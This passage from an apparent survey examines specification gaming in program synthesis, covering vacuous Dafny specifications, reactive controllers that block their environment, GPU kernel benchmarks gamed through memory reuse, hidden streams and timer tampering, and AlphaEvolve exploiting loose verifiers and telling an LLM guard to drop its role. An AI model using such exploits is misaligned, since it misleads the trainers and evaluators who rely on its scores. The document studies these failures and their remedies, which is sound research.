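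Partial credit also matters more at low scores. The true verified pass rate behind the final score of 0.097 could be anywhere from zero to 9.7%, because the average would also be about 0.097 if nearly every program had compiled and none had verified. The thesis's summary describes the score as a verified pass rate of 9.7%. In a later experiment, a larger model with up to four attempts per task verified 31.1% of the filtered validation tasks, so a better system could solve many of them.

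Tan also explains why weak specifications can dominate the early part of training. The method compares the eight programs written for one prompt, so it learns nothing from a prompt on which all eight get the same reward. Suppose the only rewards are 1 and 0, and each program succeeds independently with probability p. The chance that a group of K programs contains both successes and failures is:

1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ

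With K = 8, this is about 8% for a task the model solves once in a hundred tries and more than 99% for one it solves half the time. A small model rarely proves a real algorithm correct, but it may quite often produce `result := 0` by chance. Tasks with trivial solutions therefore supply much of the early signal. Removing them made the reward a better measure of what Tan wanted but gave the model fewer successes to learn from.

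### Whether calling a leaked helper is gaming

Tan counts both the cowbell program and the farm program as "specification hacking". The cowbell program's answer is useless to anyone with cowbells to pack, but the farm program returns the right area for every valid input, as long as the helper is correct.

*DafnyCert* defines a specification as weak if two programs that verify against it return different outputs for the same valid input. The cowbell specification is weak by this definition, since it also accepts a program that always returns 1. The farm specification is not weak, because it allows only one output for each input.

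Calling an existing function is also ordinary good practice. Someone who wanted a program for farm areas would have no reason to complain, so this is not specification gaming if the intent concerns only what the program does. Tan, however, intended the reward to teach the model to work out algorithms, and a model can earn it on the farm task without working one out. This is reward hacking from the trainer's point of view, even though the program is correct. Bursuc and colleagues expect models to use whatever a specification gives away, and they hold its writer responsible for what it gives away.

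A specification cannot always hide the solution. If the farm helper were a ghost function, the program could not call it, but the model could still copy its formula, a × b − a − b + 1, into the program. For a problem this simple, a complete specification is practically the program itself. A specification for sorting, by contrast, can require the output to be ordered and a permutation of the input, which determines the output without describing how to compute it.

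Task LC0045 in the vericoding benchmark does something similar with a variant of the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the four before it. The specification defines the sequence as a relation that Lean cannot run, so a program cannot call it to get the answer. GPT-5 wrote its own program, which carries the last four numbers forward at each step, and proved that its results satisfy the relation. The relation states the rule for the next number, but the model still had to find a program and a proof.

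### When the model also writes the specification

Tan's model worked from specifications that someone else supplied. If a user has only a request in ordinary language, a language model may have to write the specification too, and it can then produce a valid proof that establishes very little.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, showed this by rerunning an earlier system with Claude Opus 4.7. The system writes programs in Dafny and translates them into Python. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% had no postcondition, so Dafny checked such things as whether they terminate but had no statement of the right answer to check them against. The example in the system's prompt had no postcondition either, and the model followed it.

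Despite their weak specifications, 92.6% of the programs passed HumanEval's usual tests, and 77.4% passed a stricter set. The proofs could not have revealed the additional failures because they did not cover the results that the tests checked.

Vempaty and colleagues' system requires at least one postcondition that refers to a definition in a separate specification. This rules out an empty specification, but the definition can still be too weak. If the task is to find the largest number in a list, a definition called "MaxCorrect" might require only that the result be at least 0. A program that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] would satisfy it.

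When the system was tested on two sets of Rust problems, 124 of the 1,080 fully verified programs in one set (about 11%) and 229 of the 1,545 in the other (about 15%) failed hidden tests. A weak specification is one possible cause. Others include errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust and mistakes in the tests, and the totals do not show how many failures each cause produced.

For the second set, Vempaty and colleagues also checked the specifications of the 1,316 verified programs that had passed the hidden tests. One check tests whether the postcondition accepts known correct outputs and rejects known wrong ones. Only 535 of the programs (41%) had specifications that passed every check. The other 59% passed the hidden tests despite a flawed specification, probably more because of the model's programming skill than because of the specification. If a postcondition accepted wrong outputs,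 the verifier could just as easily have approved a wrong program.

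## Controllers that satisfy their specification by defeating its assumptions

Some programs satisfy a specification by making one of its assumptions false, rather than by exploiting a weak postcondition. The clearest cases come from reactive synthesis, which builds controllers for systems such as robots and traffic lights. A controller has to keep responding correctly forever in an environment it does not control, whereas a sorting program takes one input, returns an output and stops.

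A reactive synthesizer treats the problem as a game. At each step the environment chooses the inputs (a door closes, a car arrives) and the controller responds with outputs. A specification is realizable if some controller wins against everything the environment is allowed to do. Engineers write the specification in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "in the next step" to ordinary logic. Synthesis from the full logic can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, so many tools accept only a fragment that is faster to solve, called GR(1) (Generalized Reactivity (1)). It allows starting conditions, safety conditions, which must hold at every step, and liveness conditions, which must hold infinitely often.

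### An implication with a false first half

A robot cannot patrol two rooms if the door between them stays shut forever, so the designer has to assume something about the door. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, give the usual form of the resulting specification:

Ass → Gua

The specification requires the system to keep its guarantees if the environment keeps its assumptions. It is violated only when the assumptions hold and the guarantees fail, so a controller satisfies it whenever the assumptions fail, even if the guarantees fail too.

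| Assumptions hold | Guarantees hold | Specification satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Yes |

Bloem and colleagues compare such a controller to a coach who promises the team's owners a win if no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem (2015), in *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans*, describe a robot that similarly defeats its designer's assumptions about a door. The designer assumes that the door will always open again eventually, and that it never opens while the robot is standing just inside it. Both assumptions are reasonable, but they cannot both hold if the robot stays just inside the closed door forever. By staying there, the robot satisfies its specification without patrolling.

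The same thing can happen with no physical obstruction. Bloem and colleagues give a specification for a controller that answers requests (r) with grants (g):

(GF r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g)

G means "always", F "eventually" and X "in the next step", while ¬r W g means that no request comes until there is a grant, if there ever is one. The assumptions are that the environment keeps making requests forever and that it waits for a grant after each request before making another. The controller must grant every request in the next step. If the controller never grants anything, the environment cannot satisfy both assumptions. After its first request, it either stops making requests, which breaks the first assumption, or makes another without a grant, which breaks the second.

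GR(1) tools use a stricter reading of the implication, which blocks this trick. The controller must keep its safety guarantees for at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions, and here the controller misses a deadline before the environment breaks an assumption. But if the guarantee requires only that each request is eventually granted, the trick still works, because there is no moment at which the controller has broken the guarantee.

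### Why synthesizers find these controllers

In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) ran slugs, a widely used GR(1) synthesizer, on a maze of three columns and two rows. Walls separate the rows in the left and right columns, so anything moving between rows has to use the middle column. The robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. The designer assumes that a moving obstacle, which is another robot, keeps visiting the other two corners, so it will always get out of the way eventually.

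A sensible robot would wait for the obstacle to pass and then cross. The robot that slugs produced waits until the obstacle has moved to the upper row, then goes to the lower left corner and stays there permanently. If the obstacle is slow to start moving, the robot stays in the middle column instead. Both positions prevent the obstacle from ever completing its rounds, so the robot no longer has to complete its own.

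Ehlers and colleagues trace this behaviour to two features of the standard algorithm. It works outward from positions where the controller has already won, and the finished controller prioritizes the moves the algorithm found earliest. A position where the environment has no legal move counts as an immediate win, so the algorithm may find a way to trap the environment before it finds a way to the goal. The algorithm also looks for positions where the controller can safely wait for the environment to do something, such as open a door, but it does not distinguish waiting for the door to open from blocking it.

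A controller that blocks the obstacle can also be much simpler than one that doesn't. Majumdar and colleagues tried the standard algorithm on five mazes, and it returned a blocking controller every time. For a maze with 20 rows, that controller had 64 states. When they made blocking impossible by letting the obstacle jump over the robot and move two steps at a time, the same algorithm returned a controller with 3,926 states.

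### Testing whether a specification is well-separated

A specification is non-well-separated if a controller can satisfy it without meeting its guarantees, by preventing the environment from meeting its assumptions. Maoz and Ringert (2016) tested 79 specifications in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* and concluded that the problem is common.

*Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that changes the game so that the controller can win only by forcing an assumption to fail. The tool keeps the assumptions, replaces the controller's starting and safety guarantees with "true", and replaces its liveness guarantee with "false". The controller can then move however it likes but can never reach its goal, so if it can still win from a state that the environment can reach, it must be doing so by making an assumption fail.

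The door specification fails this test, since the robot can win by standing in the doorway. A tool can then look for a core, a minimal set of assumptions that causes the problem. The core in this case contains both assumptions about the door, because the environment could satisfy either one alone. *Spectra* (2019), which presents a specification language and its tools, describes an editor that highlights the core and can compute a strategy by which the controller would force the violation.

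A failed test does not prove that the synthesized controller will defeat its assumptions, because the test drops the controller's own safety guarantees, which might have prevented the blocking move. The designer may even want the controller to force a violation of the assumptions. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) gives the example of an input that the designer forgot to exclude in the assumptions but that cannot occur where the system will operate. How the controller satisfies its specification after such an input makes no difference in practice.

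Verification of existing systems has an older version of this problem, called vacuity. A circuit that can never receive a request satisfies the property "every request gets a grant", so a verifier will report a pass. Vacuity detection looks for such passes, and for parts of a property that don't affect the result. Maoz and Shalom (2020), in *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, applied the idea to specifications for synthesis and found that vacuous elements are common there too. In verification, a vacuous pass tends to be an accident, because somebody has already built the system, usually with the real task in mind. A synthesizer has only the formula, so it may build a system that satisfies the formula vacuously and does nothing useful.

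### What happened when students wrote specifications

*Using Reactive Synthesis* (Ma’ayan and Maoz, 2023) followed 20 computer science students through a 13-week course. Working in pairs with the Spectra tools, the students wrote controllers for patrolling robots, a robot vacuum cleaner and a road junction. They produced 88 specifications in 599 versions.

Six of the ten teams reported problems with non-well-separation. They complained more often about unrealizable specifications, but the synthesizer reports those at once. A non-well-separated specification yields a working controller, and the students often noticed the fault only after watching it run for a while. One team's specification was realizable, but the resulting controller met none of its guarantees.

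A timing error of one step can be enough to let a controller defeat an assumption. Another team specified a robot that had to return to its starting point when its engine developed a fault, and they assumed that the fault would disappear at the moment the robot arrived. But the environment moves first in each step, so whether the fault disappears is settled before the robot moves. The robot could therefore make the assumption false just by arriving while the fault was still present. The team fixed the specification by having the fault clear one step later.

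A third team mistakenly wrote the rule that the robot must return to its starting point as an assumption instead of a guarantee. The robot kept patrolling with a faulty engine, which violated this assumption about its own behaviour.

The tools helped with small specifications but not always with large ones. One team asked for an explanation of how its controller could force a violation and got a strategy with more than 150 states, which it found "quite impossible to follow". Every team found bugs even in specifications that were both realizable and well-separated. By design, the students had no training in how synthesis works, so experts might make fewer of these mistakes, but Maoz and Ringert's 79 specifications suggest that the problem is not confined to beginners.

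### Rewriting the assumptions

The most direct repair is to change the assumption that the controller can defeat. In *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, Maoz and Ringert (2016) assume that a loaded forklift driving forward will eventually find a station unless it stops or goes backward. They also assume that the station sensor's reading does not change while the forklift is standing still. Without the exception for stopping, the forklift could drive forward briefly and then stop between stations forever, which would violate the first assumption and let the controller satisfy its specification without delivering the cargo. The exception keeps the assumption true when the forklift stops, so the controller must still deliver.

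This takes almost no computation, but somebody has to think of the exception. Ehlers and colleagues argue that such cases can be numerous and hard to find, and that listing them all would defeat the purpose of synthesis.

A general rule would make the list unnecessary. In *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions*, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2018) argue that an assumption is meaningful only if the environment has some strategy that fulfils it whatever the agent does. A tool can check this by swapping the roles and testing whether the environment can win. If it can, the controller cannot force the environment to break the assumption. But Bloem and colleagues consider the condition rather strong, and it excludes both the door and the maze examples. Natural assumptions about shared space will often fail the check because two machines sharing a corridor can block each other.

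### Changing what counts as a good controller

Other repairs leave the specification alone and reject controllers that satisfy it in the wrong way. One proposal is to accept only admissible strategies, meaning those for which no other strategy does at least as well against every environment and better against at least one. This is useful when no controller can satisfy the specification against every environment, because it favours controllers that still work towards satisfying it. But it doesn't rule out blocking, because a controller that always blocks satisfies "Ass → Gua" against every environment, and no other strategy can do better.

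Assume-guarantee synthesis does require cooperation. It designs two components together so that both meet their specifications, and so that each still works with any version of the other that meets its own specification. This requirement leaves some problems without a solution. In an example from Bloem and colleagues, one component must keep sending signals, but never in two consecutive steps. The other must copy each signal one step later and must never be silent for two steps in a row. A pair that signals every second step satisfies both specifications. But the first component's specification also allows a signal every third step, in which case the second cannot obey both its rules, so the method finds no solution.

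Bloem and colleagues compared 11 approaches against four goals and found that none met all of them. The goals were that a controller should be correct when the assumptions hold, do as well as it can when they fail, keep trying when it cannot guarantee success, and help the environment satisfy the assumptions.

Ehlers and colleagues, and later Majumdar and colleagues, changed the GR(1) algorithm itself. Majumdar and colleagues call their extra requirement non-conflictingness. Let L(f) be the set of infinite runs that a controller f allows, and A the set of runs that meet the liveness assumptions. Writing pfx for the finite beginnings of a set of runs, they require:

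pfx(L(f)) = pfx(L(f) ∩ A)

Every finite history that can occur under the controller must have some continuation in which the environment meets its assumptions. The robot may stand in the doorway for a while, but the door must always be able to open later.

Non-conflictingness depends on what else the environment could have done, and ordinary temporal formulas describe only what happens in a single run. A designer therefore could not have ensured it by writing a stronger guarantee, so Majumdar and colleagues had to build it into the search.

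Both algorithms stay in the same complexity class as standard GR(1) synthesis, but they were slower in practice. Majumdar and colleagues report a roughly tenfold slowdown on their mazes and much larger controllers.

| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard algorithm (blocks the obstacle) | Non-conflicting algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 second | 46 states, under 1 second |
| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 seconds | 5,799 states, 201 seconds |
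| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 second | 14,259 states, 32 seconds |

On a maze of 32 by 32 cells, Ehlers and colleagues' method took 464 seconds, while the standard one took 28. This computation happens only once, before the robot runs, and a faster method is of little use if the resulting controller only makes the robot stand in the way.

Some specifications have no cooperative solution, for instance when the environment can reach a position with no legal move and the controller cannot prevent it. In such cases, Ehlers and colleagues suggest using an ordinary controller and switching to cooperative behaviour as soon as the game reaches a position that permits it.

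Non-conflictingness also guarantees only that the environment has some way to meet its assumptions, and the real environment may be unable to take it. If the obstacle in the small maze had to go back to the lower left corner to recharge before continuing to the upper right, Majumdar and colleagues' robot would still prevent it from doing so. *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) presents a similar method for building controllers that do not prevent any assumption from holding, even when they could.

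Conner and colleagues instead inspect each controller after synthesis. Their software builds controllers for robots whose actions can fail and need retrying, and they tested it on problems including a quadcopter and a warehouse-style delivery robot. One way of specifying retries relied on a fairness assumption about how attempts turn out. When combined with a memory of pending attempts, it could produce controllers that met their specification but entered cycles from which the robot could never reach its goal. An auditing program searches the finished controller for such cycles, and the software blocks deployment if it finds one.

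## Programs that exploit the checker or the benchmark

The robot in the doorway satisfied its specification by interfering with its environment. A program can also interfere with the procedure that scores it, as one of GenProg's variants did when it deleted the files containing the correct answers. Much of the recent evidence comes from GPU kernels, small programs that do the heavy arithmetic of neural networks on a graphics processor. Researchers use language models to write faster kernels and score the results automatically.

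### The parts of an evaluation harness

An evaluation harness is the software that runs a candidate program and scores it. A harness for GPU kernels has four main parts. An input generator produces arrays of random numbers. A reference program, usually written with the PyTorch library, computes the right output. A comparison checks that the candidate's output matches the reference's within a small tolerance, because rounding makes exact matches rare. A timer measures how long the candidate takes. The score is usually the speedup, which is the reference's running time divided by the candidate's. A candidate that fails the comparison gets no credit.

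Each part gives a meaningful result only if the candidate cannot affect it. That is hard to guarantee when the candidate runs in the same process as the harness, because it can reach the harness's memory and replace its functions. The table gives a published failure for each part. The failure involving the reference output comes from *Kevin* (2025), which describes a language model trained to write GPU kernels. The others come from *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), which describes an NVIDIA benchmark.

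| Part | What went wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Input generator | The timed runs repeated the same inputs, so the candidate computed the answer once and returned a stored copy | Move the inputs to a new memory address before each run, so that the candidate cannot recognize them |
| Reference output | The candidate's output occupied memory that still held the right answer | Run the candidate before the reference |
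| Comparison | The candidate returned an object that did its calculation only when the comparison read it, after the timing | Accept only ordinary, finished arrays |
| Timer | The work ran where the timer did not measure it, or the candidate replaced the timing function | Wait for all work to finish, and check that the timing functions are unchanged |

### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer. The system used language models to translate PyTorch operations into CUDA, NVIDIA's language for programming its processors, and then to speed up the resulting code. Sakana AI reported that more than 90% of the translations succeeded and that about 75% of the operations ran faster than PyTorch's own versions. The news article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reported the company's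 headline claim of a 10 to 100 times speedup.

Outsiders who tested the released kernels could not reproduce the speedups. By 24 February, Sakana had said in a correction that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code". In a number of cases, this let the system avoid the correctness check. In a longer excerpt of the statement on the wiki page *AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana credited readers such as @main_horse, apologized, said it had strengthened the harness and promised a revised paper.

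*Kevin* describes a flaw that matches this account. It was in the harness of KernelBench, the collection of 250 tasks on which Sakana had evaluated its kernels. The harness ran the candidate immediately after the reference, so the candidate's output could reuse the memory where the reference had left its answer. A kernel that computed only part of the output would then pass, because the right values for the rest were already in place, and it would be fast because it did less work.

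In Sakana's September follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a new version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13x. When they excluded the tasks they considered compromised, the average fell to 1.49x.

Most of that drop probably did not come from bypassing a check. Lange and colleagues excluded 88 tasks, and for more than 70 of them the listed faults include an inefficient reference program. One of these tasks is to multiply a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere off its diagonal. The system's kernel ran 51 times as fast as the reference because it just scales each row, while the reference doesn't take advantage of the zeros.

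This kernel gives the right answer, and anyone using that PyTorch code would welcome it, though Lange and colleagues call such speedups fake. The benchmark is at fault, because the figure of 51 mostly reflects a slow reference rather than skill at programming a graphics processor. A language model identified the inefficient references, so their exact count depends on how the model classified them.

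Other excluded tasks did have weak checks. Some produced only numbers between −0.01 and 0.01, so small that rounding errors could hide a wrong calculation. In others, the output hardly changed when the input did, so a kernel could ignore its input and still pass. KernelBench also tested each task with only one size of input, so a kernel could pass even if it failed on every other size.

Later researchers have treated Sakana's results with caution. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its own kernels with those in Sakana's public archive of about 30,000. For each of 59 problems, it takes the fastest archived kernel listed as correct, reviews it for gaming, and moves on to the next fastest if that kernel fails the review.

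### Invalid speedups and stricter harnesses

Lin and colleagues ran teams of language-model agents on all 235 problems in their benchmark and flagged 14.5% of the submissions for reward hacking. The harness gave flagged submissions no credit, so this figure is a rate of detected attempts. It may include false alarms and miss subtler cases, because part of the detection relied on a language model reading the code.

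One of their examples involves a CUDA feature that saves time by recording a series of operations and replaying it later. In one submission, the kernel ran while the recording was being made but never became part of it. The first run therefore produced the right output and passed the check, while the timed replays did nothing and finished almost instantly. Lin and colleagues describe this as a particularly sophisticated exploit, but a programmer could make the same error by accident, and a search that selects for speed would keep it in either case.

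Some agents avoided the task without tampering with the harness. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) identifies six types of hack. In one, the program calls the PyTorch operation it was supposed to replace. In another, it also passes the result through a new kernel that only copies it. As with Tan's farm program, the output is correct, but the model has not done what the trainer wanted it to learn.

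Stricter harnesses can also exclude programs that don't cheat. The NVIDIA harness bans the use of multiple CUDA streams, which let a processor work on more than one queue of operations at once, because agents had used them to hide work from the timer. Lin and colleagues accept that this ban also rules out some legitimate optimizations. They are more lenient about numerical precision, and allow a kernel to calculate with 16-bit numbers and convert the result to 32 bits if it meets a tight error limit.

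A harness can also compare the reported time with what the hardware could possibly achieve. Lin and colleagues calculate a lower limit for each problem:

T = max(arithmetic operations ÷ operations per second, bytes moved ÷ bytes per second)

The lower limit on run time for one operation from a language model is 0.06 milliseconds. If a kernel appeared to take 0.01 milliseconds, either the limit or the measurement would be wrong, and the case would go to review. This check can expose a trick that nobody anticipated, but only if the trick brings the measured time below the limit. The limit depends only on the sizes of the arrays, so a kernel that exploits a pattern in their values could legitimately run faster.

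*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, recommends the same comparison. It reports that after developers patch known exploits, new ones appear that are often harder to detect, so it advises inspecting any high-scoring output.

Other designers have moved the measurement out of the candidate's reach. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs the kernel inside a complete AI system and uses separate processes to measure the system's speed and the accuracy of its answers. Work hidden on another stream then either delays the system's response or makes its answers wrong. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Ascend processors, includes rules against gaming in the specification. A candidate earns credit for speed only if the harness can validate its output and attribute the measured time to the submitted kernel.

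*EvilGenie* (Gabor and Lynch, 2025) compared three ways to detect reward hacking by coding agents: held-out tests, a language model acting as judge, and a check for edited test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and held-out tests added little. In *ImpossibleBench*, models in a similar role did worse, missing much of the cheating on larger tasks.

### AlphaEvolve and approximate arithmetic

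A candidate program can exploit a numerical check without touching the harness's memory or files. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, keeps a population of programs, uses a language model to rewrite the better ones, and scores each new program with an evaluator supplied by the user. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several. They also reported a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the setup, such as a verifier that tested a condition only at selected points.

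One of the problems, posed by Paul Erdős, is whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others equally far from it. The first verifier treated distances as equal if they agreed to high precision. In the blog post *math discovery at scale*, Tao (2025) recalls that AlphaEvolve "promptly placed many of the points in virtually the same location", which made their distances from any other vertex practically equal.

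To fix this, the team rescaled each polygon so that its two farthest points were a distance of 1 apart, and changed the score to:

(mismatch among the vertex's four best-matched distances) ÷ (length of the polygon's shortest side)²

Dividing by the square of the gap between points removes the benefit of moving them closer together. Suppose four points lie nearly in a row, with a gap of s between neighbours, and a vertex faces the middle of the row from a distance of 1. By Pythagoras's theorem, its distances to the inner and outer points differ by about s². If s is 0.001, the mismatch is about a millionth, which a loose check would treat as zero. Dividing the mismatch by s² gives about 1, however small s is. With the new score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others at the same distance from it, which mathematicians already knew to exist, but none with four.

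Tao recommends using exact arithmetic, or interval arithmetic, which tracks the range in which each number must lie, and assuming the worst case wherever a measurement is uncertain. The team did this for the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can get round a corner in a corridor. A verifier that checks the sofa's position only at separate moments can miss the sofa passing through a wall between checks. The team's score therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. AlphaEvolve still came within 0.02% of the best possible sofa.

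An evaluator that contains a language model can also be exploited by giving that model instructions. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve had to write a program that questions three guards, played by cheap language models, to find out which door hides $110. It soon found a perfect strategy, but the guards misunderstood the convoluted questions, and the program earned only $83 on average. After several rewordings, the program told a guard to abandon its role and tell the truth, and it earned the full $110. Along the way, AlphaEvolve's language model had written that "we attack the framework of the simulation itself". Unlike GenProg's gaming, which came from random edits, this gaming involved a description of the rules and a proposal to get round them.

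### What a small proof kernel protects

A GPU harness has many parts that a candidate might disturb. A proof checker such as Lean leaves the final decision to one small program, also called a kernel but unrelated to GPU kernels. A language model can search for a proof by any method, but it must produce a complete formal proof, and the kernel checks each step against a short, fixed set of rules. A bug in the search software may prevent it from finding a proof, but can't make the kernel accept an invalid one. To get a false theorem accepted, a program would have to find an error in the kernel itself. The kernel is short enough for experts to study closely, and other programmers can write their own versions as a second check.

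Ma and colleagues explain that Dafny, Verus and the Python verifier Nagini turn a program and its specification into logical claims and pass them to an SMT solver. The user has to trust both the translation and the solver, which together are much larger than Lean's kernel. SILO, the network that learned to delete branches from assembly code, benefited from an error in how its verifiers handled jumps.

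Even a perfect kernel cannot determine whether a formal statement captures what the user wanted, as with the empty list in task LC0033. The kernel also accepts any axiom the user adds, even a false one, so the vericoding benchmark's script has to search for claims accepted without proof. The kernel does not check the compiler that turns a verified program into machine code, or the script that runs the checker and records the result.

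### An audit that overrules the verifier

Ma and colleagues trained language models with rewards based on Dafny and Nagini, and let an audit of the submitted program overrule the verifier. They audited the program rather than the model's written reasoning because earlier research had found that penalizing the reasoning teaches models to hide what they are doing.

The audit checks both the specification and the proof. It extracts the specification from the submission and compares it with the original. The model may reformat the specification, but the submission fails if any clause is missing, weaker or stronger. The audit also searches for commands that make the verifier accept a claim without proof, and it rejects any that the model added.

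The verifier divides its work into proof obligations, such as showing that an array index stays within bounds. Ω is the weighted share of these that a submission meets. The environment fixes the list of obligations before the model starts, so the model can't raise Ω by choosing easier ones. The score starts at Ω, gains 2 points if the program verifies and passes the audit, loses 1 if the specification has changed, and loses 3 if the proof check fails.

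| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof that passes the audit | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Program that verifies only because the model changed the specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Program with an added assumption that bypasses proof | −2 or less |

One training episode shows why passing the verifier was not enough. After identifying the specification as impossible to satisfy, the model added an unchecked assumption, and the verifier reported that every obligation had been met. Without the audit, the submission would have earned the full bonus, but it received the largest penalty instead. The model's reasoning on the next turn addressed whether the check would miss an assumption phrased differently.

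During training, audit failures fell to nearly zero on the Dafny tasks and to 0.4% of submissions when the model wrote code for SWE-Proof. On held-out code-writing tasks, the largest model passed both the verifier and the audit on 93.5% of Dafny tasks, up from 66.1%, and on 100% of SWE-Proof tasks, up from 56.3%.

The low failure rates include only the failures that the audit can detect. The specification check is reliable because it compares each specification with the original. The proof check depends on a list of forbidden commands, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it is only as strong as that list. If a model exploited a command missing from the list, the submission would count as a success.

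On the Dafny tasks, the model reached 93.5% with a reward that gave partial credit for incomplete proofs, and 71.0% in a comparison run with a simple pass-or-fail reward. Both rewards required a sound proof, so the difference reflects the partial credit, and the higher success rates don't measure what the audit contributed.

The audit also covers only the program that the verifier checks. In each SWE-Proof task, that is a Nagini program that models how a software fix should behave, and the fix itself is separate code. Ma and colleagues had the model write both. When a second model helped with the proofs, at most 88.1% of the Nagini programs on held-out tasks verified with their specifications intact, and at most 72.5% of the fixes passed the software project's own hidden tests.

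## Whether stronger search makes gaming more common

A flaw in a checker or a specification does harm only if the search finds a program that exploits it. A stronger search should find more such programs, but it should also find more correct ones. A designer can strengthen a search by trying more candidates, allowing a richer programming language, training a model for longer or starting from a more capable model, and these changes have different effects.

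### How many wrong programs survive the tests

Suppose a search tries N wrong candidates, and each has probability q of passing any one test. If the results of m tests are independent, the expected number of wrong candidates that pass them all is:

N · qᵐ

Let q be 0.5 and m be 32, the number of test inputs STOKE uses by default. Among a million wrong candidates, the expected number that pass every test is about 0.0002, so the tests are almost as good as a proof. Among 10¹² wrong candidates, it is about 233. A few more tests would fix this. Each new test halves the expected number, so 20 more make up for a search a million times as large.

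Real test results are not independent, though. Some wrong programs fail almost everywhere, while others differ from the intended program only on inputs that nobody thought to test. Let f be the share of wrong candidates that behave correctly on every input the test writer would ever choose. The expected number of survivors becomes:

N · (f + (1 − f) · qᵐ)

As m grows, the second term approaches zero, leaving N · f. If f is one in a million, a search through 10¹² wrong candidates leaves a million that still pass, and no number of further tests of the same kind will remove them. A thousand more uniformly random inputs would not have exposed STOKE's faulty sign functions. Massalin's search, limited to short programs, probably had a small f.

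### Returning the first survivor or the fastest

How often a search returns a wrong program depends on how many correct programs pass the tests, as well as how many wrong ones do. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 is correct, and one in a million is wrong but passes the tests. If the search stops at the first passing program, that program will be wrong about one time in 1,000. A larger budget makes the search more likely to find a passing program but doesn't change the odds that the program is wrong.

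The odds do change if the search keeps going and returns the fastest program that passed. Suppose the wrong program is faster than the correct one. After 10,000 candidates, the search has almost certainly found the correct program and has only a 1% chance of having found the wrong one. After 10 million candidates, with the same tests, it has almost certainly found both, so it returns the wrong one.

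Wrong programs that pass the tests are often fast because they leave out work. Returning an empty list, for example, takes almost no time compared with sorting the input. If the tests don't check some part of the job, a program can save instructions by omitting it, so a search for the shortest or fastest passing program tends to favour programs that do only what the tests check. Preferring short programs at least discourages long tables of stored answers, but preferring fast ones does not, since looking up an answer can be very quick.

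### Larger search spaces in program repair

Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, measured what happens when repair tools have more candidate patches to choose from. They used two tools that search the same space in different orders. SPR orders patches by handwritten rules, and Prophet orders them by a statistical model learned from human developers' patches. They tested both tools on the 69 genuine defects in GenProg's benchmark.

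Long and Rinard kept the tests fixed and enlarged the search space in two ways. They raised the number of program statements a tool could edit from 100 to as many as 2,000, and they allowed more kinds of edits. In the standard search space, a new condition could only check whether a value equalled some constant. One extension added "less than", "greater than" and comparisons between two variables. Another let the tool replace a value with a small expression such as a sum. These changes produced 16 search spaces, and each tool had 12 hours per defect.

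The table compares the standard space (200 statements, no extensions) with the largest one (2,000 statements, both extensions). It counts only defects for which the space contained a correct patch.

| | Prophet, standard | Prophet, largest | SPR, standard | SPR, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects with a correct patch in the space | 19 | 24 | 19 | 24 |
| Correct patch passed first | 15 | 6 | 11 | 7 |
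| Wrong patch passed first | 4 | 11 | 7 | 9 |
| Nothing passed in 12 hours | 0 | 7 | 1 | 8 |

The largest space contained correct patches for five more defects, yet Prophet put a correct patch first for nine fewer. Some of that loss came from gaming and some from lack of time, and the intermediate settings help to separate the two. When Long and Rinard allowed the richer conditions but kept the limit of 200 statements, the number of defects for which Prophet put a correct patch first fell from 15 to 11, entirely because wrong patches passed first. Outside the PHP project, the number of passing patches Prophet found rose from 2,564 to 10,968. When they instead raised the limit to 2,000 statements without allowing the richer conditions, the number of defects with a correct patch first also fell to 11, but mainly because Prophet ran out of time.

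Stronger tests seem to make passing patches much more likely to be correct. PHP had 8,471 tests, while no other project had more than 773. In the standard search space, 18 of the 285 passing patches that Prophet found for PHP were correct, compared with 7 of the 2,564 it found for all the other projects. The projects differ in other ways, but Long and Rinard attribute the gap to the tests.

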